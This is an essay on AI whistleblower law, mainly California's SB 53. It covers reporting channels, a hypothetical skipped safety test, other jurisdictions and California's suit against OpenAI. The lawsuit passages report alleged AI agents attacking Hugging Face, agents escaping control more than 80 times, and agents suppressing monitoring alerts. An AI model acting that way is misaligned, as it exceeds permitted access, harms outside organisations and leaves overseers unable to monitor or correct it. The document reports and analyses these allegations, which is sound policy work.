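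Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A violation is usually much easier to show, because breaking the company's published framework is a violation even if nobody can prove that the model is dangerous. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation happened.

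Under the law, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes journalists and outside assessors, so the law does not protect employees who go public after other channels fail, a protection requested in the *Right to Warn* letter.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is critical of the law overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies inform employees of their rights.

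If a company dismisses an employee after she makes a report, she must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

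Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had warned his superiors about monitorability. These rules might protect those warnings if he reasonably believed that they revealed a violation or a catastrophic danger, but probably would not protect his messages to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for another organisation. OpenAI says it dismissed Korbak for breaking its information policies, and in court it would have to prove that this reason was independent of his warnings.

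SB 53 is of little use to employees who object to military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The petitioners at Google could not have used it to challenge the Pentagon deal itself.

### A skipped test, four days before a launch

Suppose a company's framework requires testing the final version of every model for biological-weapons risks. On the Monday before a Friday launch, a tester learns that her team tested only an earlier version.

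A safety employee who wants to report that her company skipped a promised test first needs to check which document contains the promise. If it is the framework the company published under SB 53, skipping the test is a violation. If the promise is only in a blog post or an internal manual, she would have to argue that the company misled the public or that the danger is severe enough to report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53, refers to its *Preparedness Framework*, so a court might have to decide how much of the *Preparedness Framework* is binding.

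Her options then differ mainly in speed.

| Where she reports | What SB 53 provides | Chance of stopping Friday's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague who can correct the problem | Protection from retaliation | Good, if that person can reach the executives and persuade them |
| The anonymous internal channel | An update every month; directors see reports at least every quarter | Poor, unless somebody reads the report at once and acts |
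| The attorney general | Protection from retaliation; the state can sue for a penalty | Poor, because the state would need evidence and a court order within four days |
| A journalist or outside assessor | No protection | Uncertain, and she risks her job |

SB 53 itself gives the attorney general no power to hold back a model's release, and the penalty for skipping the test would come long after the launch. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of delay. In the hypothetical negotiation above, a week's delay cost the company $50 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would be 2% of what it saved by skipping a week of testing.

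Her best chance may be to write to the company's lawyers. By Friday the company has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. If the summary implied that the team had tested the final version, it would be materially false. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that defence would be much harder to make once the lawyers had read her message. Legal risk was the most effective argument for the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, and here the lawyers would have a statute to cite.

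Who else could intervene depends on the company. At Anthropic, the tester can report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could refuse to approve the release before Friday. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could halt it, but a quarterly report would reach directors too late, so she would have to contact the committee directly. It is unclear whether SB 53 would protect that message. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Kolter, does not sit on her employer's board, so he may not count as a person with authority over her. She could reduce the risk by reporting to her manager first and asking him to forward the report.

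### Other laws and a voluntary accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to have safety protocols. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so New York employees must rely on their state's general labour law. Illinois has passed an audit law that gives outside reviewers a role California's legislators dropped.

The European Union gives whistleblowers broader protection. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered people, including contractors, who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect people who go public if they have already reported the problem and the authorities have not acted. The directive mainly helps people working in the EU, and most of the leading developers' staff work elsewhere.

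On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A safety employee whose company failed to appoint an auditor could cite the accord within the company but could not enforce it in court. She might have a better case if the company falsely told the public that it had an auditor, because SB 53 and consumer law both restrict false statements.

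### California takes OpenAI to court

In its case against OpenAI, California is using a similar argument about public statements. The state sued on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's account.

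The first of California's two claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, and that the company let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value. The claim concerns the testing itself, regardless of what OpenAI told its customers about it.

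The allegation most relevant to safety staff is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes this allegation in its introduction but does not name the policies. An employee normally cannot sue her employer for ignoring an internal rule. But if a company has assured customers that it tests models safely, a broken rule can help show that it knew the assurance was untrue. A tester's written warning could also help show this.

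The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power struggled to get information that safety staff see every day. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

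OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

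California wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and asks for a court order requiring OpenAI to make its testing and development safe.

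Such an order could help safety staff more than any fine. If a judge required live monitoring of every test, for example, executives who switched it off would risk contempt of court, and they could not remove the requirement by rewriting company policy. But the case may take years, or end in a settlement with weaker terms. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

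### Whether legal duties make companies promise less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own safety framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. A cautious lawyer will advise it to publish a framework that commits it to little.

OpenAI's two frameworks are the best evidence that this happens. Not For Private Gain calls the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI can be fined for breaking, a "watered-down version" of the *Preparedness Framework*. The campaign found that the newer document lacks the halt for Critical models and the Safety Advisory Group's defined role. OpenAI's only statement about outside testing in the newer document is that it "may solicit and obtain input".

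The comparison doesn't prove that fear of penalties caused the difference. OpenAI wrote the newer document to meet particular legal requirements and may have left out anything those requirements did not cover. It kept the older framework, and in August 2026 it slowed work on Astra after a test result under that framework. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. That would fit the same pattern, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason.

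Lawsuits could also discourage people from writing things down. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October eight more states sued, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe although its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). An executive who expects her staff's warnings to appear in a complaint may ask them to phone instead. What a company publishes can also be used against it in court. California's complaint uses OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI research report on how hard capable models are to supervise.

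There is also evidence that legal pressure has not stopped OpenAI from disclosing incidents. On 16 September, while investigators were already examining the Hugging Face attack, the company published new disclosure rules and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. It then published the October disclosure that California later used against it. Staying silent also carries legal risks, because SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to pass employees' complaints to directors. A written record can also help a company in court if it shows that executives considered an objection and dealt with it.

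So far, the evidence that companies are weakening their promises is stronger than the evidence that employees are sharing less internally, but outsiders would hardly notice if employees stopped writing to each other. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that companies were following their rules, that employees were afraid to report, or that the frameworks contained too little to violate.

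California lets companies write the rules they must follow, so they can lower their risk by promising less. A fixed legal minimum, such as fourteen days of testing on the final version, would prevent this only for the rule it covers. Legislators would also have to choose a number that makes sense for both current and future models.
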